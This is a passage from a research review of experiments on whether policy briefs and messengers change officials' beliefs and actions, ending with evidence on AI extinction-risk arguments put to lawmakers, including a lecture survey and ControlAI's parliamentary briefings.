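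Briefings mostly influenced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, as measured by how often they had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer concludes that information polarized legislators' positions, but it may not have polarized their beliefs. Suppose legislators cosponsor a bill when their support reaches 7 out of 10, and a briefing raises everyone's support by one point. Someone who started at 6 will now cosponsor and someone who started at 3 won't, although the briefing moved both equally.

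These legislators may have been unusually short of information. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans some years earlier, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. After the committee closed, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Officials who already hear from committees and lobbyists may have less use for a one-page report.

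Cosponsoring a bill also doesn't mean it will become law. Only six of the 16 bills reached the House floor, and the scholarship bill was not among those that passed. Zelizer attributes most of the failures to cost, which a cosponsor can do little about.

### Research language in bills before Congress

*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, the programme that the later emailed fact sheets built on. The trial began in 2019 with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and covered policies on children and families.

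The programme's staff first ask legislative aides what they are working on and what evidence they need. They then train researchers with relevant expertise, match them with the office and arrange meetings. An office may ask the researchers for a brief, testimony or help with wording a bill. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, including briefs, speakers and policy analysis. Control offices in the trial received publicly available research materials.

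Crowley and colleagues read the 2,029 bills that the offices introduced over the next six months. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained research language. They report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the programme introduced at least one bill with such language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed the content of the bills rather than their number.

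The size of the effect depends on whether "23.30% more" is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were of equal size, the rates were about 58% and 72% under the first reading, and about 54% and 77% under the second. With roughly 48 offices in each group, a simple comparison would show a gap as large as the first by chance alone about one time in six, and a gap as large as the second much less often.

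Research language is also a loose measure of whether evidence shaped a bill. The team counted calls for new research as well as references to studies and statistics, so a bill that required an agency to commission a study could count even if no existing finding had influenced it. Because the researchers could suggest wording, some of the new language may have come directly from them.

The survey of congressional staff also had mixed results. Offices in the programme valued research for understanding issues 7% more than control offices did. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or defending a position.

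Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, argue that references to scientific evidence in bills matter because bills with them are more likely to pass. In a review of 30 years of federal behavioural health bills, those that explicitly mentioned scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But experienced sponsors with large staffs may be better at both citing research and passing bills, so the correlation can't show that adding a citation to an otherwise identical bill would improve its chances.

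### What American cities did with their own results

An official might ignore a brief because the research was done elsewhere, or because acting on it would take too much work. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) studied cases in which neither should have been a problem. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomized trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply behavioural science. Most of the trials tested a new or reworded message to residents, such as a clearer letter to people with unpaid traffic fines.

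City staff helped design the messages, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Afterwards, the Behavioural Insights Team gave each city a presentation and a non-technical report of a few pages, much like a policy brief on the city's own data.

Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved what it had sent to residents since the trial. They also requested copies of any current messages, a stricter check than the phone survey in Brazil. They counted a city as adopting a measure if it had used one of the tested versions at any point after the trial.

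| Trials | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 73 | 27% |
| No effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect, not significant | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Positive and significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% |
| City already sent the message before the trial | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| City first sent the message in the trial | 6 of 52 | 12% |

Cities adopted messages that had clearly worked only 5 percentage points more often than messages that had not, with a margin of error of more than 25 points in either direction. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference could also be due to chance. There were too few trials to rule out a moderate influence of evidence on adoption.

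Whether the city had already been sending the message made a far larger difference. The team had asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to predict the results. On average, they expected this difference to be 11 points, but it was 55. It was about as large for online messages as for printed ones, so postage and printing can't explain it. It also remained when the team compared trials within the same city.

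DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. If a city sends a letter every year, someone already has the job of sending it, and adopting the better version means replacing some text. If the city sent the letter only for the trial, somebody has to decide to send it again and find staff to do it. The cities that failed to adopt a new message had stopped sending anything, rather than choosing different wording.

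Ignorance of the results is an unlikely explanation. Fifteen city employees mentioned the findings years later, and 14 of them remembered the findings correctly. When the team asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages, they ranked having decision-makers make it a priority first, and put stronger evidence and reminders near the bottom. One official explained that evaluation work was an extra, so without a manager's backing "it falls off their priority list".

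Evidence was only weakly related to adoption overall, but it seems to have mattered more when cities already had a routine in place and acting on the evidence took little effort. Among messages that cities already sent, they adopted nine of the ten with significant benefits and five of the 11 without. Among new messages, they adopted one of the 23 with significant benefits and five of the other 29. These numbers are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

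This part of the study is observational, because trials weren't randomly assigned to use an existing message. For instance, existing messages were more often about collecting debts, which may matter more to cities. The gap remains after adjusting for the policy area and many other features, but the trials may differ in ways the team didn't measure.

The team also re-analysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session influenced the content of reminders more in municipalities that were already sending letters. The estimate is very imprecise, and a model without this difference fits the data about as well. Hjort and colleagues had not asked which municipalities sent letters before the convention, so their data can't show whether the difference is real.

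### When information led to action

In the 2012 trial, people who had read the brief were no more likely than placebo readers to say that they had changed their policies or practice. It is natural to look for what was different about the experiments in which officials did act:

| | What people received | What they could do about it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 trial | A three-page brief by email, for two groups with an opinion piece | Mostly call for better research | No detectable change in policy or practice |
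| Brazilian mayors | A 45-minute session, a template letter and a printed brief | Send reminders to taxpayers | Adoption up 10 points for those who attended |
| State legislators | A short meeting and one-page reports | Cosponsor a bill | Cosponsorship up 5 points |
| Congressional offices | Meetings with researchers chosen to fit their needs | Put research language in their own bills | More offices did so |

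In all three later experiments, the action took little money or effort, was ready to use and was within the official's power. A mayor could order the letters, a legislator could sign a bill without anyone's permission, and a congressional office could choose the wording of its own draft. The 2012 brief gave its readers little to do, and most of them were not officials.

But in the American cities, most of the new messages lapsed even though they cost little, had passed every approval and had already gone out once. A cheap, available measure also needs someone whose job is to continue it. This matters less for cosponsoring a bill, which a legislator does once, than for a letter that a city must send every year. Researchers who measure a single act shortly after a briefing may therefore be too optimistic about policies that need continued work.

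Another difference is personal contact, which all three experiments with positive results included. Contact solves the problem of unread documents. More than a third of invited mayors came to the session and every legislator agreed to be briefed, whereas only about 3% of American state legislators' offices clicked on the link in the email about childhood adversity. Contact may also make officials trust the source more or feel obliged to act. But the American cities had plenty of contact with the Behavioural Insights Team, often over months, so contact doesn't guarantee action either.

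No study here isolates any of these features, for example by randomly giving some officials the document alone and others the document with a meeting, or by pairing the same evidence with an easy request for some and a hard one for others. The experiments with meetings also had clearer messages, easier actions and recipients with more authority, so comparing them with the 2012 trial doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Trusted hosts may have helped as well, since the mayors' own association ran the convention and a caucus of legislators backed the veterans briefings.

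The size of the studies may also explain some of the contrast. If 10% of placebo readers in the 2012 trial would have changed their practice anyway, the trial could reliably have detected only a rise of at least roughly 14 points with the people who remained after one week. It would usually have missed an effect as large as the one Zelizer found, or as large as the effect of attending the session in Brazil.

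Separating the effect of a brief from the effect of a meeting would take a large experiment. If a brief alone led 10% of officials to act and a brief with a meeting led 15% to act, the experiment would need about 680 officials in each group to detect the difference reliably. Of the experiments in which officials acted, only the one in Brazil was large enough, but the mayors in it received the printed brief right after attending the session, so the two effects can't be separated.

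## Experiments that vary the messenger

In the 2012 trial, a well-known author's name had no detectable effect on beliefs. This gives little support to the claim that who delivers a brief matters more than what it says. Later experiments, some of them with officials, test the claim more directly.

### What would establish the claim

To compare source with content, a researcher has to vary both independently in the same study and measure both effects on the same scale. The simplest design has four groups, who read a strong or a weak version of a brief under a trusted or an unfamiliar name. Suppose average support for the policy, out of 100, comes out like this:

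| | Unfamiliar name | Trusted name |
|---|---|---|
| Weak version | 50 | 54 |
| Strong version | 60 | 64 |

Here the name has an effect of 4 points and the content has an effect of 10. A researcher who varied only the name would find the 4-point effect but could not compare it with the effect of the content.

Even in the full design, the results depend on how far apart the researcher makes the two versions. If the strong version were only slightly better than the weak one, the content might make a difference of 2 points, and the name would seem to matter more. One way to avoid this problem is to measure the trade-off between source and content, for example by estimating how large a loss in a programme's effect an official would accept in exchange for a trusted recommendation.

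### The same research under different names

The largest messenger effects among officials come from Canada. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports an experiment with 701 policy analysts in four provincial governments. They read summaries of research on the minimum wage and income splitting (a tax policy) and rated how credible each summary was. For many of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' affiliations but left the text unchanged.

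In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein gives two examples from the first round of the experiment in British Columbia. Analysts who saw a minimum-wage study attributed to its true source, the right-leaning Fraser Institute, rated it the least credible of the studies on that subject. When Doberstein attributed it to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%. The odds of a higher rating fell by 68% for a real University of Toronto study that he attributed to a left-leaning think tank.

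A change in odds sounds larger than the same change in percentage points. If 40% of analysts would have called the Fraser study credible under Fraser's own name, a rise of nearly 300% in the odds would take that to about 72%, which is still a very large effect for a change of name. Doberstein picked these cases as illustrations, so the typical effect was probably smaller. Overall, analysts trusted academic research most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups.

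Doberstein measured credibility, and readers can find research credible without being persuaded by it. Most of the local policymakers who read the obesity briefs believed them, but fewer than half said they were likely to use them. Doberstein also didn't vary the strength of the research on a known scale, so his results can't show whether the name attached to the research mattered more than the evidence.

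### An expert's recommendation against a measured effect

*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) comes closer to a common scale. People at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops repeatedly chose between two hypothetical programmes for raising school enrolment. Each programme came with a study that had found a gain of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The studies also varied in method, location and precision, and a local expert recommended some of the programmes.

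Nobody had to say what a recommendation was worth, because Vivalt and colleagues could infer it from the choices. Their model gives each programme a score,

$$V = \beta \times \text{impact} + \gamma \times \text{recommended} + \dots$$

and assumes that the chance of choosing programme A over programme B is

$$\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}$$

A recommendation adds $\gamma$ to the score and each percentage point of enrolment adds $\beta$, so a recommendation is worth $\gamma/\beta$ percentage points of enrolment. In Vivalt and colleagues' draft of February 2024, an extra point of enrolment multiplied the odds that a policymaker would choose a programme by 1.050, and a recommendation multiplied them by 1.298. Taking logarithms gives $\beta = 0.049$ and $\gamma = 0.261$, so a recommendation was worth about 5.3 points (5.4 before rounding).

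In the final version, an expert's recommendation was worth as much to policymakers as an effect 5.0 points larger. They also preferred a programme tested in their own country unless one tested in another region had an effect at least 5.8 points larger. The draft put this second figure at 6.4, which is easy to mistake for the value of the expert's recommendation. Five points is a lot in this field. The draft cites 36 cash-transfer programmes whose median effect on enrolment was 5.1 points, so a policymaker might give up nearly the whole effect of a typical programme for one expert's recommendation.

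However, the estimate is imprecise. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt 2025) reports a standard error of 2.84, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 10.6. The estimate comes from 407 choices by fewer than 70 policymakers, who each made at least six. The other participants, mostly staff of the two banks, valued the recommendation at 2.0 points. The estimate for all participants together is 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.5, and is probably the safer number to remember.

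The expert's recommendation mattered about as much as a 5-point difference in impact, so the result also doesn't show that the expert counted for more than the evidence. By the draft's figures, a policymaker choosing between two otherwise identical programmes would pick the recommended one about 56% of the time. If the programmes differed only in impact, by the full 10 points, the policymaker would pick the better one about 62% of the time.

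That 62% is oddly low, since it means 38% of choices would favour a programme with no measured effect over one that raised enrolment by 10 points. If participants were merely careless, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would shrink and their ratio would stay about the same. But if they gave too little attention to effect sizes in particular, as the federal employees in Toma and Bell's study did, the low $\beta$ would inflate the estimated value of everything else. They may also have cared mainly about whether a result was statistically significant. Vivalt notes in *How much do policymakers and policy practitioners weigh context and local expertise* that significance seems to account for most of the preference for large and precise effects. Percentage points would then be a poor unit for measuring other preferences, because a point that made a result significant would matter far more than any other.

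A local expert's recommendation also changes both the messenger and the information, because participants learn that someone who knows the area thinks the programme will work there. When there was no recommendation, they may have assumed that an expert had assessed the programme and advised against it. Policymakers valued a local study about as highly as a local expert's recommendation, which suggests that they wanted local knowledge in any form.

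### Party and political support

*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2015) tested how officials' interest in a policy depended on its record of success and on which party had adopted it. American local officials read short descriptions of policies that other communities had tried and were asked whether they wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing than others. They became more willing when the description either stressed that the policy had succeeded or said that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. However, wanting to learn more is a form of attention that commits an official to very little.

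*What policymakers want* compares the influence of political support and evidence on one scale, though it has no messenger. Its 1,713 participants were American local government employees, only 2.5% of them elected, who chose between pairs of hypothetical programmes. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable political conditions, such as a supportive council, made them 8.9 points more likely to recommend a programme than unfavourable ones did, about a third of the difference between a large effect and none.

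The same experiment suggests that content can change how credible a source seems. Participants judged studies that reported large effects to be more rigorous, even though the researchers had randomized effect size and method separately. A reader impressed by a finding may trust whoever produced it, which would make the messenger look important in any study that doesn't randomize the messenger and the finding separately.

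### Colleagues as messengers

These were all surveys. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer used his briefings on veterans bills to study how briefing one legislator affected their officemates. He combined the original experiment with a second one in the same legislature, which covered 81 legislators and another 16 bills. Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two others. Because the briefings on each bill were randomly assigned, Zelizer could compare unbriefed legislators whose officemate had been briefed with those whose officemate had not.

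The share of bills that legislators cosponsored was:

| | Officemate not briefed | Officemate briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator not briefed | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| Legislator briefed | 20.8% | 19.7% |

Zelizer's second experiment had, by chance, assigned more briefings on bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this and for legislators' different habits, he found that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points and having a briefed officemate raised it by 3.5. On these estimates, for every ten cosponsorships that briefings produced directly, they produced nearly eight more through officemates.

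So a colleague's influence was roughly as large as that of a briefing from staff, but the study can't separate the effect of the source from that of the content. Zelizer couldn't tell whether the officemate passed on facts from the briefing or just said "I'm signing this one". Legislators also choose their officemates, usually friends from nearby districts, and none in the study shared an office with a member of the other party. The result therefore applies to trusted allies and may not extend to a colleague recruited by a campaigner.

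Having a briefed officemate raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor, but by only 0.3 points on bills that died in committee. Zelizer attributes the difference to legislators asking each other for guidance when they have to decide. He didn't randomize which bills reached the floor, though, so the two groups of bills may have differed in other ways.

Zelizer also concludes that briefings and cues reinforce each other, since together they raised cosponsorship by 11.8 points, more than the 8.0-point sum of their separate effects. This conclusion is less secure because the raw figures show no extra gain from receiving both, only 88 legislator-bill pairs received both, and the evidence that the combined effect exceeds the sum is borderline.

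The cue effect may also be fragile. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, reports an effect of 0.0 points in the first experiment, with a standard error of 1.9, and 6.4 points in the second, with a standard error of 3.0. The models differ slightly, but the overall effect evidently comes mostly from the second experiment. This matters for anyone hoping that a few briefings will cause support to spread from one lawmaker to another, as ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports has happened.

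The second experiment contains the most direct field test of the messenger. Zelizer randomly assigned some legislators to a briefing from the caucus's staffer and others to one from an advocate for a veterans' interest group. After adjustment, the staffer raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate by 0.7. The standard errors are 3.7 and 3.6, so the neutral messenger's larger effect could easily be due to chance. The advocate also seemed to affect the officemates of the legislators briefed (4.4 points) more than the legislators themselves, which is hard to explain except as noise. Because there was only one staffer and one advocate, any real difference might have come from their personalities as much as their employers.

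### Tests on the public

The experiments that best separate the effect of the source from the effect of the content used members of the public. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI would help the environment or that it would harm it, in a message from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

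Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The positive message raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4, a gap of about 50. The messenger made a difference of 0.3 points for the positive message and 2.1 for the negative one. The gap between the two messages was about 10 points on support for stricter regulation of AI companies. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

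Brodeur and colleagues' comparison favoured content, however, because they varied it more than the messenger. The two messages were opposites, but the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on scientific authority. An industry lobbyist might have been less persuasive than either messenger. Brodeur and colleagues cite one earlier experiment with a wider range of messengers, in which Hafner and colleagues (2019) tested four types on households choosing how to heat their homes. There too, the content made a large difference and the messenger made none.

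In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) varied only the label saying who wrote a message. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it.

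Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger). Even a 2.9-point difference would be less than a third of the average rise. Gallegos and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so part of the 9.7 points may come from asking people twice. They also described both the AI and the human author as experts, and chose policies on which few people had firm views. Their result shows that readers didn't much care whether an expert was human, but it leaves open whether they would care about an author's expertise or political loyalties.

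Neither experiment can replace a test on officials. A legislator has to defend a position later and may worry about who else holds it, while an online participant has no reason to do either.

### Three reasons a messenger may matter

The first is competence. An official may think a university is more likely than a lobby group to get the analysis right. Doberstein's experiment mostly measures this judgment, though the labels also signal political leanings. The value that Vivalt and colleagues' participants put on a local expert probably reflects judgments about competence too.

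An endorsement may also make it politically safe to agree with a brief. A legislator who already believes the brief may not support a bill based on it until a respected colleague has signed on. Anonymous surveys tend to miss this effect because nobody knows who gave which answer. A researcher could isolate it by varying both the endorser and whether the official's response is public. If the endorser changed only public responses, it would be because agreeing had become safer. A change in private beliefs would suggest instead that officials trusted the endorser's competence.

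Butler and Pereira, in *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?*, suggest another way to separate motives. Details about a policy's trade-offs should affect officials' preferences if they use a party's endorsement as a clue to what the policy is like, but not if they are only imitating their party.

The third reason is access, since officials may be more likely to open a brief from someone they know. This could have the largest effect of the three, but survey experiments can't detect it because everyone in them is handed the text. If officials open 10% of emails from a stranger and 30% from someone they know, the familiar name triples the effect of sending the brief, even if it doesn't make the text more persuasive. An author would have to make the brief three times as persuasive to those who read it to match that.

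The three reasons lead to different advice. If a group lacks credibility, it needs a respected institution to check its work. If its readers agree in private but stay silent, it needs a political ally to speak first. If its emails go unopened, it needs an introduction. A famous scientist might give the group credibility without getting its silent readers to speak up.

### When it makes sense to defer

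Relying on the source can be reasonable for an official who can't check a study and has little else to go on. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six countries, most of whom treated unreliable evidence as informative. Officials like these may do better by choosing a good source than by judging the evidence themselves.

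How much an endorsement should count depends on how often the source would have given it anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{works} \mid \text{endorsed})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{endorsed})} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})} \times \frac{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{works})}{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{fails})}$$

An official might think a programme is as likely to work as to fail. A university team would endorse it 80% of the time if it works and 20% if it fails, so the team's endorsement should raise the official's confidence that it works from 50% to 80%. An advocacy group would endorse it 95% of the time if it works and 90% if it fails, so the group's endorsement should raise the official's confidence only to about 51%, however clever its staff are. The group's refusal to endorse would be more informative, because it would happen 5% of the time if the programme works and 10% if it fails.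 A refusal should lower the official's confidence from 50% to 33%.

By this reasoning, the Canadian analysts had grounds to discount think tanks whose conclusions always suit their ideology. But the discount should shrink once a reader has checked the data and methods, because the reader can then judge the work directly instead of relying on the think tank's name. Doberstein thinks the analysts were prudent to consider the source but may have gone too far and neglected the content. He also warns that they may not scrutinize academics enough, although academics have biases too and sometimes leave null results unpublished.

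It is less clear whether officials should favour local experts. Vivalt reports that the average result of past studies correctly predicts the direction of a similar new study's result only about 60% of the time, which is a good reason to want local advice. But researchers disagree about how well local experts forecast a programme's effects, so their advice may not be much better. Following one's own party can be sensible for a similar reason. *How do public officials learn about policy?* points out that governments of the same party tend to face similar problems and demands.

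Zelizer's results suggest that legislators sometimes sign a bill because a colleague did. If four legislators sign because a fifth did, the five signatures represent one judgment, so a long list of supporters may be weaker evidence of a bill's merits than it appears.

### How far the claim holds

In the experiments with the public, the content changed beliefs far more than the messenger did. No experiment here makes the same comparison for officials' beliefs. When officials chose between programmes, a recommendation influenced their choice about as much as a moderate difference in effect did, and the recommendation also gave them information. Names strongly affected how credible Canadian analysts found a study, but there is no measure of the effect of content to compare this with.

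The evidence on officials' actions supports a narrower claim, that trusted colleagues can spread support for a bill that is about to reach a vote. We don't yet know whether a neutral messenger gets more cosponsors than an advocate, because Zelizer's test was too small to settle the question.

The claim is most likely to be true of attention, but none of these experiments tested it by sending officials the same brief from different senders. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Detecting a rise in the open rate from 15% to 20% would take about 900 offices per sender, and Purtle and colleagues emailed more than 6,000 American state legislators. If the researcher also sent each office one of two versions of the text and recorded what legislators then did, the same experiment could compare how source and content affect action. Detecting a difference in action would take many more offices,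 though.

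## What is known about AI arguments put to lawmakers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a brief or any other message changes officials' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. In the closest randomized experiment, researchers emailed lawmakers about AI and recorded whether they clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. The other evidence is a survey at a public lecture, a campaign's account of its own meetings, and focus groups with voters.

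### Emails about AI to state legislators

In late 2021, about a year before the launch of ChatGPT, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly varied whether each email offered a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank with a link to its website. They also randomly varied whether it presented AI mainly as an issue of economic and technological competition or mainly as an ethical one. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

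The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background email, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30% in a London School of Economics blog article.

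These are relative increases, and the absolute effect could be quite small. Neither the paper's abstract nor the article gives the share of offices that engaged with the background email. If it was 3%, stories would have raised it to 4.0% and expert information to 3.8%, or about one extra response for every 100 offices emailed. That 3% is about the click rate for the first email about childhood adversity that Purtle and colleagues sent to state legislators. If the share was 10%, the figures would be 13.4% and 12.8%.

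Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are just as effective as expert information. With three groups of about 2,400 offices each and a 3% base rate, the difference between the two would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, which is larger than the estimated effect of expert information. So the experiment gives advocates no reason to prefer one over the other, but it doesn't rule out a real difference.

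The comparison with the background email may also make both the story and the fact sheet look more effective than they were. The emails containing them gave legislators who wanted to know more about AI an obvious link to click, while the background email offered only an organization's website and the webinar. Some of the extra engagement may therefore come from having something specific to read, whatever its style. Webinar sign-ups would be a fairer comparison, because every office received that invitation.

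The blog article describes the stories as "just as persuasive" as expert information, but a click doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. A story can attract readers and still reduce their support for the policy it promotes, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found with state legislators and childcare policies.

The ethical and economic versions did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party, which surprised the researchers because so much official discussion of AI concerned innovation. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that most need outside information may therefore be the hardest for advocates to reach. However, they did not randomize legislatures' resources or whether states had passed AI laws, and states differ in many other ways.

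The experiment did not test arguments about catastrophic risk. A warning about extinction depends on legislators taking a forecast seriously, whereas a story about a wrongful arrest appeals to their concern about something that has already happened. Officials have also heard far more about AI since 2021, so an email today is less likely to be their introduction to the subject.

### A survey before and after a lecture

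Direct measurements of people changing their minds about extinction risk come from a March 2026 event at Harvard, though the audience was not made up of officials. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

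In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

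The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 chose the same range both times. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average is a better guide to the size of the change because a few people near the middle can shift the median by a whole 20-point range.

People who said they had known little about the subject moved most:

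| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is what the updating rule predicts if newcomers were less sure of their first answers. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which makes the pattern less reliable. People who found the talk eye-opening might have decided afterward that they had known little beforehand, and this would produce the same pattern. The fall among experts also comes from just two people.

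There was no control group. Outside news is unlikely to explain the changed estimates, since only about an hour passed between the surveys, but social pressure plausibly could. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they should report a higher number, even anonymously. They find some reassurance in the tendency of people who changed their estimates to also become more confident, which they see as a sign that beliefs really changed. But someone eager to agree with the speaker could have raised both their estimate and their stated confidence. Asking again a few weeks later would have been a better check.

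The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2% on a similar question about extinction, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. A lawmaker who starts at 5% might react quite differently from someone who starts at 50% and has chosen to spend an evening on the topic.

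We also can't tell whether the change in belief made the audience better informed. Hjort and colleagues could compare Brazilian officials' new estimates with the trial result they had shown them, but there is no known correct figure for the probability of extinction. The Harvard audience ended up even further from the AI researchers' median, though the researchers could be wrong. The speaker and the moderator reported the results themselves.

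### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

The most detailed account of presenting extinction risk to lawmakers is ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British Parliament, reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

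ControlAI asked these lawmakers to support a public statement on AI, and more than 100 had done so by February 2026. When García Martínez first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

The prediction that no lawmaker would sign was wrong. We don't need a control group to establish this, because one signature would have disproved the prediction and ControlAI collected more than 100 from across the parties. This is useful to campaigners because it shows that people who work in a parliament can misjudge what their colleagues will support in public. It doesn't show that extinction risk is a popular cause there, since about 6% of the roughly 1,700 members of the legislatures that ControlAI approached had signed.

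The supporters signed a statement that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". That is true whatever a lawmaker thinks of the risk, and the statement does not itself assert that AI may cause extinction. The supporters also endorsed its claim that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would compromise national and global security, and its call for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

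A lawmaker could sign because they feared extinction, worried about national security, wanted technology companies regulated, or wanted to hold ministers to a promise. The signatures are good evidence of public action, but weak evidence of how many supporters changed their beliefs, or in what way. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), ControlAI's account, treats a signature as acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. That description is fair because a lawmaker can acknowledge a concern without sharing it.

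The effect of the briefings themselves is much harder to work out. By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. At that rate, 126 meetings would have produced about 42 supporters, fewer than half of the eventual total. Either later meetings were much more successful, or many supporters joined without meeting her, perhaps after briefings by her colleagues that her figures leave out.

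Her own account suggests both. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, and numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some lawmakers got involved without any contact with ControlAI. García Martínez believes support was by then spreading from one parliamentarian to the next.

That may well have happened, but support would also have accelerated if something outside Parliament had made everyone more receptive at once. Growing numbers of constituents were using ControlAI's email tool to write to their MPs. García Martínez also mentions the visible pace of AI development and sexualized deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate. Zelizer could rule out such explanations because he assigned briefings at random, but ControlAI had no comparable group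 of unbriefed lawmakers.

The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who did not reply. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI, and only later relied on writing to people she didn't know. The one-in-three figure therefore can't be applied to Parliament as a whole.

ControlAI is also reporting on its own campaign, and the posts encourage others to do similar work. García Martínez is fairly candid about the campaign's early difficulties and warns readers not to mistake politeness for agreement. She sensibly counts signatures, introductions and offers to host events as signs of agreement instead. But she chose which meetings and remarks to describe, and no outsider has checked how the lawmakers themselves explain their support.

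Even if the meetings caused much of the support, they would be weak evidence about short briefs, because ControlAI offered 45 minutes of discussion, usually with two members of staff, and followed up repeatedly. García Martínez also brought newspaper articles to leave behind and a list of the experts who had signed the original warning about extinction. She used the list because she felt a policy adviser could not make the claim credibly on her own authority.

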